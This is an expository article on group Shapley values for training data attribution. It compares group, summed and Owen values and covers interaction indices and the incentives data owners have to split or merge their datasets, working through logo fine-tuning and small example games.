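# Group Shapley values for training data: what changes when influence is attributed to brands, artists or sources and not to single examples

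## What a Shapley value of training data measures, for one example and for a group

Training data attribution measures how much particular training data contributed to a behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour can be as narrow as one generated image or as broad as accuracy on a whole test set. Researchers use attribution to find mislabelled examples, audit datasets, and work out how a company might pay the people whose work went into its model. One family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Anyone applying the rule to training data has to choose the players, which can be individual images or the brands, artists or hospitals that supplied them.

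If an image generator can draw the Starbucks logo, which of its training images gave it that ability? Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this question in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They fine-tuned (continued training) Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, on logo images from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same four brands in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, with 30 images from each.

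### Utility, players and marginal contributions

Any answer starts from a utility, a number that scores a model trained on a given subset of the data. For a classifier the usual choice is accuracy. A generator has no right answers to count, so Wang and colleagues use the log-likelihood of one finished image x, meaning the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to it:

U(S) = log p_S(x)

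Here p_S is the model trained on the subset S. The utility is high if a model trained on S alone would readily have produced the same picture. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so strictly the utility is an average over repeated training runs. The utility of the empty subset is the score of the base model before it is trained on any of the four brands.

A player is a unit that enters or leaves the training set as a whole. Its marginal contribution to a subset S is the change in utility when it joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). This contribution depends heavily on S. A photograph of the Starbucks logo may add a lot to a training set that has none, and almost nothing to one that already has 29. The contribution also depends on the learning algorithm and the choice of utility, so an image that is valuable for one model and purpose can be worthless for another. Ghorbani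 and Zou (2019) stress in *What is your data worth?* that a data value is never a universal property of the data.

### The Shapley value

Since the marginal contribution changes with the company a player keeps, some rule has to average over the possible companies. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the rule in its most intuitive form. Line the players up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let them arrive one at a time. A player's value is the gain it brings, on average, at the moment it arrives. As a formula, for n players:

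φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i, because the players ahead of i can be ordered in |S|! ways, those behind in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and all n players in n! ways.

With four brands as players, the Shapley value of Starbucks is a weighted average of eight marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other three brands that can precede it in an ordering. Starbucks comes first in a quarter of the orderings, so its gain over the base model has weight 1/4. It comes second in another quarter, after one of three possible brands, so each of those three gains has weight 1/12. The three gains when it comes third, after a pair of brands, also have weight 1/12 each. Its gain when it comes last,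 after all three other brands, has weight 1/4. Each subset size therefore has the same total weight, regardless of how many subsets have that size.

In Shapley's glove example, one trader has a left glove, two traders have a right glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. A given right glove adds a dollar only if it comes after the left glove and before the other right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each right glove therefore has a Shapley value of 1/6 of a dollar, and the left glove has a value of 2/3. No glove sells for anything alone, so the whole dollar comes from interaction. Interaction is the part of a utility that appears only when several players are present together, and the Shapley value divides it among them.

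The case for this rule over others rests on four axioms:

- **Null player:** a player that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if the utility is a weighted sum of two scores, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values for the two scores.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all players add up to the utility of the full set minus the utility of the empty set.

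Only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties. Linearity means that the value for an average over 20 generated logos is the average of the 20 separate values. Efficiency fixes the total to be shared, which for the logos is the amount by which the four brands together raise the log-likelihood above that of the base model. None of the four brands gets credit for what Stable Diffusion learned about logos from its original training data, because that is already part of the base model.

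The case for the Shapley value depends more on efficiency than the early literature suggests. The first three axioms do not determine the formula up to a constant, although Ghorbani and Zou, who were among the first to apply the Shapley value to training data, wrote that their versions of these axioms did. They had listed them as their conditions for an equitable valuation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that a class of rules called semivalues satisfies all three. One of these is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every subset, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. Anyone who does not need shares that add up to a fixed total therefore has a weaker reason to prefer the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues, who propose paying owners in proportion to the ratios of Shapley values, acknowledge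 that efficiency loses its meaning once the values become ratios, so another semivalue might work as well.

### How it differs from leaving one player out

The simplest semivalue is the leave-one-out effect, the change in utility when one player leaves the full training set:

U(all players) − U(all players except i)

This is only the last of the eight terms in the Starbucks example. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore describe the Shapley value as the leave-one-out effect averaged over all possible subsets.

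Duplicates show how Shapley values differ from leave-one-out effects. Wang and colleagues consider two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data barely changes the model because the other's remain, so both leave-one-out effects are close to zero, even if the model would perform very poorly without both. The Shapley value gives each owner half of what the pair contributes. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) works out the general case for a utility in which a cluster of interchangeable examples contributes a fixed amount u as soon as one member is present. An example is credited with u only when it is the first of its cluster to be added, so in a cluster of 30 its Shapley value is u/30, while its leave-one-out effect is zero.

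Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more than the total value. If a left glove and a right glove are worth a dollar only as a pair, removing either one loses the whole dollar, so the two effects sum to two dollars. The Shapley value gives each glove 50 cents.

The leave-one-out effect is still the right measure of what would happen to the finished model if Starbucks withdrew its images. The Shapley value doesn't answer that question, because it also averages over training sets that nobody used. Wang and colleagues call it unjust to pay nothing to either owner of a duplicated example. That seems right for royalties, but it is a claim about how to share credit, not a prediction about removal. Splitting credit equally also has a drawback when choosing which examples to discard. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* treats the low values of examples in large clusters as a bias, because a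 pruning rule that drops the lowest values first could delete a useful cluster entirely.

### Two candidates for the value of a group

So far a player could be an image or a brand, but the distinction matters from here on. If each of the 120 images is its own player, the formula yields 120 point Shapley values. There are then two natural ways to get one number for Starbucks.

The first is the group Shapley value. It requires a grouping, which is a division of the training set into non-overlapping groups, and treats each group as a single player. The formula is the same, except that n is 4 instead of 120 and S ranges over sets of brands. The second is the summed Shapley value, which keeps the images as players and adds up the 30 of the 120 point values that belong to Starbucks. Lee and colleagues call this sum the faithful group Shapley value.

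| | Group Shapley value | Summed Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 4 brands | 120 images |
| Training sets involved | all 30 images of a brand, or none | any mixture of images |
| Total over the four brands | U(all) − U(∅) | U(all) − U(∅) |

By the efficiency property, summed values and group values add up to the same total across all groups, but each group's share can differ because the two methods use different training sets. A model trained on only seven of the Starbucks images and twelve of the Google images counts toward the summed value but not the group value, which always includes or excludes a brand's images together.

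Ghorbani and Zou proposed the first route, which follows the same procedure as for single examples, "replacing the data point i by group i". They argued that point values take too much computation when the training set is very large, and that group values are easier to interpret and more robust. For a model that predicts heart disease, for example, an analyst could sort patients into bins by age, gender and ethnicity and value each bin. They also valued hospital centres and patient groups in this way. Most later work on owners follows them, including that of Wang and colleagues. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a method for text-to-image models, the players are contributors such as artists or brands, identified by the names that appear in the prompts. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) takes whole data owners as players and studies how one owner's value changes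 as the number of other owners grows.

### What exact values cost

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the utility of every subset of players, and each utility requires a trained model. Four brands have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, so sixteen models are enough, including the base model. The same sixteen models can be used for any number of generated images, because each new image requires new likelihood calculations but no new training. With 120 separate images as players, there are 2¹²⁰ subsets, about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Leave-one-out effects require only five models for the brands and 121 for the images.

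Most of the computation goes into training, as *Local Shapley* (2026) points out. An efficient exact method is unlikely for general utilities, because computing even one player's value is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems with no known efficient solution. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou shuffle the players, add them to the training set one at a time, record each gain in utility, and average over many shuffles. They also stop a shuffle early once the utility is close to that of the full set, because later players should add almost nothing. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the estimates usually settle after about as many shuffles as there are players. For 120 images, that is about 14,000 training runs without early stopping. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes retraining methods of this kind as too computationally demanding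 even for small models.

Lee and colleagues devised an algorithm that estimates the sum of a group's point values directly, without estimating each one. For a group that makes up a fixed share of the data, the number of utility evaluations grows roughly in line with n, apart from logarithmic factors, while estimating each value separately and adding them takes roughly n². The guarantee assumes that a single example has less effect as the training set grows.

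Influence functions avoid retraining by using the finished model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example. They therefore estimate the leave-one-out effect, not the Shapley value. Their mathematics also fits neural networks poorly because, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes, developers rarely train these networks to convergence.

Treating single images as players raises problems besides money. The summed value gives models trained on one image, or on two, as much total weight as models trained on 119, and it is unclear what the score of a generator fine-tuned on one photograph means. Lee and colleagues therefore pad very small training sets with uninformative data up to a minimum size. When brands are the players, the smallest nonempty fine-tuning set has 30 images. Random variation between training runs can also obscure the effect of one image, whereas Wang and colleagues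 consider this variation minimal when each player is a whole data source.

### Groups of input features are something else

The name "group Shapley" also refers to a method that attributes predictions to groups of input features, not to training data. *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) explains a trained model's individual predictions. The players are groups of input features, the facts that the model receives about one case. In one example, a model uses 23 features to estimate the chance that a driver will make an insurance claim. The features are grouped into personal information, track record and car information. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the group value of his track record measures how much that record raised his predicted risk.

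The algebra and the computational saving are the same as for the group Shapley value of training data. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. The utility differs because it is the model's expected prediction given only some of the facts about the driver, so no subset requires retraining, and the result does not show which past customers' records led the model to count penalty points against a driver. Jullum and colleagues also considered adding up the values of single features, but rejected this because it saves no computation and because such sums are not, in general, Shapley values of the groups.

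## How grouping changes the value: the algebra and a three-image example

Summed and group Shapley values add up to the same total across brands, so if one method gives Starbucks a higher value than the other, it must give at least one other brand a lower value. Only some interactions cause these differences, and splitting the utility into its interactions shows which ones.

### The utility as a sum of interactions

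Suppose that training on one photograph of the Starbucks logo, a, raises the log-likelihood of a generated logo by 5. Another photograph, b, also raises it by 5 on its own, but the two together raise it by only 7 because they overlap. The 7 is then the sum of 5 for a, 5 for b and −3 for the pair. A third photograph would bring a term of its own, two more pair terms, and a term for all three together, which covers whatever the smaller terms leave unexplained. For any number of images,

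U(S) = U(∅) + Σ d(T)

where the sum runs over all nonempty subsets T of S. If T has one member, d(T) is what that image adds on its own. If T has several, d(T) is their interaction. For a pair it equals U({a, b}) − U({a}) − U({b}) + U(∅), and in general

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) U(R)

with R running over all subsets of T. Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. Every utility has exactly one decomposition of this kind, as Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show. With 120 images there are about 10³⁶ dividends, so nobody computes them all, but they make it easy to see what a Shapley value does.

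He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, write the Shapley value of player i as

φ(i) = Σ d(T)/|T|

over all sets T that contain i. The reason is simple. When images arrive in a random order, d(T) enters the utility only when the last member of T arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. Each of the two photographs above therefore gets 5 − 3/2 = 3.5.

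The same argument works when images arrive in whole groups, such as brands. Let g(T) be the number of groups with at least one image in T. The term d(T) enters the utility when the last of these groups arrives. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets d(T)/g(T).

### The gap between group and summed values

The two candidates for the value of a group G are therefore

group value = Σ d(T) / g(T)

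summed value = Σ d(T) × |T ∩ G| / |T|

where both sums run over the sets T that touch G. The group value splits each interaction equally among the groups involved, whereas the summed value splits it by head count. The gap between them is

group value − summed value = Σ d(T) × [ 1/g(T) − |T ∩ G|/|T| ]

The bracket depends only on how the images in T divide among the groups. For two brands, A and B, it looks like this:

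| Images in T | A's share, group value | A's share, summed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number from A, none from B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one from A, one from B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| two from A, one from B | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| two from A, two from B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 29 from A, one from B | 1/2 | 29/30 | −7/15 |

A pair of images either belongs to one group or has one member in each of two groups, and the bracket is zero in both cases. So if a utility has no interactions beyond pairs, group values equal summed values, however the data is grouped and however strong the pair interactions are. The smallest interaction that can make them differ is a three-way one, with two images in one group and one in another. Larger interactions make them differ whenever the images in T are divided unevenly among their groups.

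When an interaction is uneven and d(T) is positive, the group with more of the images in T gets less from it under the group value than under the summed value, and when d(T) is negative, that group bears less of the loss. The two values can differ even when the groups are the same size, because the bracket counts only the images in T. For example, two brands with 30 photographs each can have group values that differ from their summed values if the interactions involve more photographs from one of them.

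An estimate that uses only first- and second-order terms therefore cannot detect the gap. Examples are the second-order values that *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) adds up by text domain and the pairwise interactions in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026).

Heidari and colleagues built a task in which interactions among three or more pieces of data had to be common enough to matter. To answer a question, a model must chain three relations, for example by starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some of the 24 groups of training data teach the same relation and so can replace one another, while others teach different relations that the model needs together. The researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 combinations of groups, out of about 16.8 million possible combinations. They then fitted two kinds of datamodel,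 a formula that predicts the outcome of training from the groups included. A datamodel that allowed interactions of any order had 89% less error on unseen combinations than one that added up a fixed score for each group.

The interactions in that experiment were strong by design. The same team's experiment on fine-tuning a model with factual associations is closer to ordinary practice, and the advantage there was much smaller. Fixed scores explained 58% of the variance in outcomes, and the interaction model explained 67%. The interaction model also beat a datamodel limited to pairs, so interactions beyond pairs probably mattered too. In image classification, *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for finding a small number of important interactions, found both kinds of joint effect among the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Some very similar images were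 redundant, and some images from different classes together shaped the boundary between those classes.

### Three images and three utilities

The smallest example that shows the gap has three images. Brand A owns a and b, and brand B owns c. Consider three possible utilities, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- **Any image:** the utility is 1 if at least one image is present. This fits three near-identical photographs, any of which is enough to teach the model the logo.
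- **All three:** the utility is 1 only if every image is present. This fits a question that requires three separate facts.
- **Two of three:** the utility is 1 if at least two images are present. This fits a model that needs to see something twice before it learns it.

The three images are interchangeable in every case, and the total is always 1. By symmetry and efficiency, each point value is 1/3, so A's summed value is always 2/3. A brand's group value is the average of what it adds over the two orders in which the brands can arrive. With the any-image utility, the first brand to arrive adds 1, and with the all-three utility, the last one does, so each brand gets 1/2 in both cases. With the two-of-three utility, A brings two images and adds 1 whether it arrives first or last, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.

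| Utility | d(T), singles | d(T), pairs | d(T), triple | A's summed value | A's group value | Loss if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The gap formula gives the same answers. Only the triple divides unevenly between the brands, and its bracket for A is −1/6. A's gap is therefore −1/6 with the any-image and all-three utilities, and −2 × (−1/6) = 1/3 with the two-of-three utility.

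The two-of-three case is the hardest to judge. Image c is exactly as useful as a or b, but B's group value is zero because the group calculation always adds A's two images together. Lee and colleagues point out that a group can receive zero even though its members have nonzero marginal contributions to some mixtures of images. Whether that is unfair depends on whether A's images could have been licensed separately. If A only licenses them together, c adds nothing. If a developer could have licensed a alone, adding c would have been as useful as adding b, and a zero payment looks much harder to defend.

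### Redundant and indispensable data get the same value

Every point value and every group value is the same under the any-image utility as under the all-three utility. Yet a developer can delete all of A's images without hurting the model under the any-image utility, whereas deleting even one of them ruins it under the all-three utility.

This is no accident of the example. Set the utility of the empty set to zero, as subtracting a constant changes no Shapley value. For any utility U on a full set N, define its dual as

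U*(S) = U(N) − U(N without S)

This is the loss from removing S from the full set. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) studies the same construction for votes. A set of voters wins in the dual game if the other voters cannot win without it in the original game. One of Abe's proofs shows that the dual of "any member is enough" is "every member is necessary". These are the two utilities above. The two-of-three utility is its own dual.

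A utility and its dual always have the same Shapley values, a property called self-duality. To see why, reverse the order of arrival. What a player adds to the dual when it arrives after a set P is

U*(P ∪ {i}) − U*(P) = U(N without P) − U(N without P and i)

This is what the player adds to the original utility when it arrives after everyone else outside P, as it does in the reversed order. All orders are equally likely, so the two averages are equal. The argument holds whether the players are images or brands, so it applies to point, summed and group values.

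Self-duality also applies to utilities that are not all-or-nothing. According to *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008), the dual of a convex game is concave. In a convex game a player adds more as the set it joins grows, and in a concave game it adds less. Every game with synergy therefore has a dual with diminishing returns and the same Shapley values.

Shapley values alone do not show whether two owners' data are redundant or useful only in combination. If two owners have nearly identical data, the case Wang and colleagues use to argue against leave-one-out effects, and together they raise the log-likelihood of a generated picture by 10, each gets 5. One owner's withdrawal would then change almost nothing. If their data were useful only in combination, each would still get 5, but one owner's withdrawal would remove the full gain of 10. The difference matters to a developer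 deciding which licence to renew and to an owner deciding how hard to bargain. Computing the two Shapley values already requires a model trained on each owner's data alone, and the score of either model is enough to tell the two cases apart.

The sum of a group's individual Shapley values also differs from its group Shapley value when owners hold unequal numbers of duplicates. Suppose one owner has 30 near-copies of an image, another has 10, and any one copy is enough to produce the full value. The summed values are then 3/4 and 1/4 of the total, while the group values are 1/2 each.

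Even when a group's value equals the sum of its members' values, it can differ from the utility lost by removing the group. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, give an example with four players, A, B, C and D. A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other cooperation has any effect. Every interaction is between two players, so the group and summed values agree. {A, B} and {A, C} both have a value of 1, but removing A and B loses one unit, whereas removing A and C loses both.

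Kępczyński and Skibski propose a different measure, the Union Shapley value, which removes the members of a group one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has when it leaves. It is 1/2 for {A, B} and 1 for {A, C}, which matches the order of the damage from removing them. But it can't replace measuring removal directly. For brand A in the three-image example, it is 5/6 with the any-image utility, where removing A loses no utility, and 1/3 with the all-three utility, where removing A loses all of it. The order is wrong because the measure adds up Shapley values, which are averages over smaller training sets, instead of measuring the loss from the full one.

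### The value of a group depends on how others are grouped

The group value divides d(T) by the number of groups with images in T. A brand's value can therefore change when only other images are regrouped, even though every image and the trained model stay the same. The summed value cannot change in this way, because the fraction |T ∩ G|/|T| does not depend on how the images outside G are grouped.

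Suppose there is a fourth image, e, so that A owns a and b while B owns c and e. With the any-image utility, A's group value is 1/2. If B transfers e to a separate company, there are three groups, any of which is enough on its own, and A's value falls to 1/3.

The change can also go the other way. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least three of the four images are present. With two brands, neither has three images alone, so each gets 1/2. After B splits, A and either small company together have three images, but the two small companies together have only two. A now adds 1 whenever it arrives second or third, so its value rises to 2/3. A's summed value is 1/2 before and after the split, under both utilities.

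Lee and colleagues treat this change in value as a defect. They rule it out with an axiom called faithfulness, under which a group's value must not depend on how the rest of the data is subdivided. Whether an owner gains by splitting depends on the utility, as the two cases above suggest. The dependence on grouping is more general, and it affects audits even when no one is suspected of manipulation. For example, a hospital's group value may change merely because the analyst records two other hospitals as one.

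### When the two values agree

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, prove that group and summed values are equal under one condition. Their method trains a neural network to predict the Shapley values of training images for each new test image, and they use groups to reduce the cost. Take any collection of groups, and let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of examples from it. Let S₀ be any set of examples from the other groups. The condition is

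U(S₀ ∪ S₁) − U(S₀ ∪ S₂) = U(S₁) − U(S₂)

In words, the effect of swapping one set of a group's examples for another doesn't depend on what the other groups supply. Setting S₂ to the empty set shows that d(T) is zero for every T that contains examples from more than one group. The utility is then a sum of scores, one for each group, and both the group value and the summed value equal U(G) − U(∅).

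This is a very strong condition. If it held for the four logo brands, the value of Starbucks would equal both the gain from training on Starbucks images alone and the leave-one-out effect, so dividing the credit would not require sixteen models or a Shapley value. The condition fails when owners' data overlap.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Under the gap formula, groups can interact without creating a gap as long as the interactions involve only pairs of examples or divide evenly among the groups they touch. Sun and colleagues adapted their proof from *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021), a technical report on groups of input features. That report also compares the two kinds of value in simulations with ten features divided into three or five groups. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not increase the gap. Correlation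 between the features did, even without any products. That makes sense, because the utility there is an expected prediction given some of the features, and when features are correlated, the information one feature adds depends on which others are already known.

For a different model, which adds up cosines of single features and nonlinear functions of two features from different groups, Jullum and colleagues report a large gap between the two values even when all features are independent. With independent features, the utility has no interactions beyond pairs, so the exact gap must be zero. The reported gap probably comes from estimating each expected prediction from 1,000 random samples, not from the nonlinear pair interactions.

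### What a group value hides, and how the Owen value divides it

A group value of 1 could come from two images that contribute 1/2 each, or from one that contributes 3 and a mislabelled one that contributes −2. Someone who wants to clean the dataset, or a brand that wants to pay its photographers, needs to know how much each image contributes.

The simplest approach is to divide the group value equally. Sun and colleagues include this as an option and bound its error. If their condition holds and the point values within a group differ by at most ε, an equal share differs from the true point value by at most (1 − 1/|G|) × ε. Equal division is therefore safe only when the members of a group have nearly equal values. With the mislabelled image, ε is 5 and the group has two members, so the bound is 2.5. The actual error is also 2.5, since each image gets 1/2 instead of 3 or −2.

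The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, is a more careful way to divide the same amount. It averages a player's marginal contributions only over orders in which each group arrives as an uninterrupted block. Members of A can come in any order among themselves, but no image from B can come between them. In terms of dividends, image i in group G receives

Owen value of i = Σ d(T) / ( g(T) × |T ∩ G| )

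over all sets T that contain i. Each interaction is first split equally among the groups it touches and then equally among the members of T in each group. The Owen values of a group's members therefore add up to the group value. Game theorists call the game with whole groups as players the quotient game, and this is the quotient game property.

*What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) gives an explicit formula for blocks of two, which shows why the Owen values in a block add up to the block's group Shapley value. In a block of images a and b, each image joins first half the time. When their Owen values are added, the utilities of the training sets that contain only one of them cancel, leaving the gain from adding both at once.

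There is also a two-step procedure, which *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide, 2024) sets out in detail. The first step computes, for every subset of A's images, the group value A would have if it brought only that subset. The second step uses these numbers as a new utility on A's images and computes ordinary Shapley values from it.

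For the three-image example the intermediate numbers are informative:

| Utility | A's value if it brings only a | A's value if it brings a and b | Owen values of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Two of three | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The final Owen values are the same for redundant and indispensable images, as expected from self-duality, but the intermediate numbers differ. Without b, A would keep its full value under the any-image utility but lose all of it under the all-three utility.

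One argument for the Owen value is a uniqueness result cited by Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide. Among rules that reduce to the Shapley value when every group has one member, only the Owen value has both the quotient game property and the balanced contributions property. Balanced contributions means that if a and b belong to the same group and b leaves to stand alone, a's value changes by as much as b's would if a left instead. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) recommends the Owen value for input features that naturally come in groups, such as records of payments that are 30 or 60 days late in a credit model. It also found that the choice of method visibly changed the weight of whole groups.

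An image's Owen value can differ from its point value. With the any-image utility, a has a point value of 1/3 and an Owen value of 1/4. The two agree when no interaction involves more than two images, for the same reason that group and summed values agree. Otherwise, the Owen value measures what an image is worth given that the brand negotiates as a block, which may or may not be the right basis for paying the photographer.

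Exact Owen values also take a lot of computation. With four brands of 30 images each, the values for one brand's images require about 8.6 billion training sets, because every subset of that brand's images has to be combined with every subset of the other three brands. That is far fewer than the 2¹²⁰ subsets of all 120 images, but still too many models to train, so in practice the values have to be estimated from samples or with an approximation of the utility that takes less computation.

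Sun and colleagues use a related shortcut. To value an image, they treat the members of its own group as separate players and every other group as a single player. They say this uses the idea of the Owen value, but unlike in the Owen value, images from other groups can arrive between two members of the same group, and the results need not add up to the total. With the two-of-three utility, a and b would each get 1/3 and c would get zero, which leaves a third of the total unassigned. Their method corrects such shortfalls by adding the same amount to every image's value, which here would give c a ninth of the total for reasons unrelated to its contribution.

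### What interaction indices add

Since a single value per group cannot distinguish redundancy from mutual need, the natural supplement is a number for each pair of groups. The best-known one is the Shapley interaction index of Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens. For brands A and B it is a weighted average, over all sets S of the other brands, of

U(S ∪ {A, B}) − U(S ∪ {A}) − U(S ∪ {B}) + U(S)

A negative index means the brands tend to replace each other, and a positive index means they tend to reinforce each other. The three-image example has no other brands, so the index is a single difference. It is −1 with the any-image utility and +1 with the all-three utility, a distinction the group values do not show. For the four logo brands, the six pairwise indices use the same sixteen models as the group values, so they require no extra training. Anyone who publishes group values for a handful of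 owners might as well publish these indices too.

The index is an average, so it can be zero even when two images interact. With the two-of-three utility, images a and b are both needed when c is absent, but either one is enough when c is present. These two effects cancel, so the index for a and b is zero.

Indices for three or more players are harder to interpret. Grabisch and Roubens require their index to follow a recursive rule. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains it, the interaction of a set equals the interaction of all but one of its members when the remaining one is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. For a, b and c this gives +1 with the any-image utility, −2 with the two-of-three utility and +1 with the all-three utility. Redundant triples and mutually necessary triples therefore get the same positive number. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions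 in Simple Games* (2024) warns that the index of a triple switches between positive and negative as the number of members needed for success grows, so its sign does not reliably show whether the three help or replace one another.

These indices are also not shares of a total. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains, the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy an efficiency axiom, so the values and interactions together need not add up to the total utility. With the any-image utility, they add up to 1/2 instead of 1. The Shapley–Taylor index, a later alternative, satisfies efficiency but uses a different set of axioms. A royalty scheme that paid for interactions separately would need something like it.

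With many groups, the indices have to be estimated. Heidari and colleagues compute them from a fitted datamodel, without training any further models. When all methods had the same number of training runs, one version of this method had the lowest average error of those compared on their chained-relations task, for Shapley values and for interactions of two and three groups.

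## Splitting, merging and copying: what theory says about choosing the groups

Owners can influence how a training set is divided into groups. If royalties are based on group values, a company can register its images under one name or several, whichever pays better.

### When splitting pays

Lee and colleagues use the term "shell company attack" for an owner who divides its data among several nominally separate companies. They prove a condition under which this pays on average. Suppose all examples are independent draws from one distribution, so that the expected utility depends only on the number of examples, s. Call it Ū(s). If

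Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0

for every s, an owner who splits one group into two raises its total expected group value. The expression is the third difference of Ū. With diminishing returns, each new example adds less than the one before, and the third difference is positive if these drops get smaller and smaller.

Two invented learning curves show that diminishing returns alone are not enough. Owners A and B have two examples each, and A considers splitting its two between separate companies.

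| Gains from the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th example | A's value as one group | A's total after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 8, 7, 5, 1 | 10.5 | 10 |

Returns diminish on both curves. On the first, the marginal gain falls by 4, then 2, then 1, so the third difference is positive and A gains by splitting. On the second, it falls by 1, then 2, then 4, so the third difference is negative and A does better as one group. Two small owners on that curve would gain by merging. In general, splitting loses and merging gains whenever the third difference is negative throughout, because every inequality in the proof then reverses.

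The order of arrival explains this. On the first curve, A as a single group adds 12 if it arrives before B and 3 if it arrives after, for an average of 7.5. After A splits into two companies, B arrives between them in a third of the orders. In those orders, the first company adds 8 and the second adds 1, for a total of 9. This is higher than the average of 7.5 on the first curve but lower than the average of 10.5 on the second.

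For any number of other owners, the proof tracks the overlap between the two halves, meaning how much less they add together than separately. If the other owners have already supplied x examples, and the halves have a and b examples, the overlap is

Δ(x) = Ū(x + a) + Ū(x + b) − Ū(x) − Ū(x + a + b)

The gain from splitting is a weighted sum of these overlaps, with positive weights when few other owners are present and negative weights when many are. With one other owner, the gain is [Δ(0) − Δ(x)]/6, where x is the number of examples that owner has. On the first curve, this is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Splitting therefore raises the owner's total value if the halves overlap less as other data accumulates, which a positive third difference guarantees. If the third difference is zero, splitting changes nothing, which fits the earlier finding that interactions between pairs of examples never make group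 values differ from summed values.

As evidence that the condition holds, Lee and colleagues cite studies in which performance saturates as more data of the same kind is added. The smooth power-law curves common in such studies satisfy the condition. A curve that starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off does not satisfy it everywhere, so an owner could lose by splitting. The proposition also makes the strong assumption of a single distribution. Photographs of the Google and Starbucks logos come from different distributions, so for particular brands the proposition is only a guide.

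Splitting can also raise an owner's share when data are useful only in combination. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two owners, A and B, whose data are worth nothing separately and 1 together. Each has a group value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two identities and both parts are indispensable, each of the three players gets 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total. With k parts, A gets k/(k + 1). A fee for each extra identity would limit this. The second identity brings A another 1/6 of the total and the third only 1/12, so a fee of a tenth of the total would make a third identity unprofitable.

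### The faithfulness axiom and the summed value

Lee and colleagues respond by asking what a group's value should satisfy in the first place. They propose five axioms:

- **Null player:** a group gets zero if none of its subsets ever changes the utility of any other set of examples.
- **Symmetry:** two groups of equal size get the same value if their members can be paired so that replacing any of them with their partners never changes the utility.
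- **Linearity and efficiency:** these two are the same as Shapley's, with groups in place of players.
- **Faithfulness:** a group has the same value in every grouping that contains it.

The new axiom, faithfulness, requires that a group's value not depend on how the other data are grouped. Together with efficiency, it also removes the reward for splitting one's own data. If Starbucks splits in two, every other brand keeps its value, so the values of the two halves must add up to what Starbucks had before.

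Only the summed Shapley value satisfies all five axioms. If every example is in its own group, the first four axioms become Shapley's, so each example must get its point Shapley value. If the 30 Starbucks images are then put in one group and the other 90 images are left on their own, those 90 keep their point values by faithfulness. Efficiency gives Starbucks the rest of the total, which is the sum of its 30 point values. Faithfulness also means that the value of Starbucks stays the same however the other 90 images are grouped.

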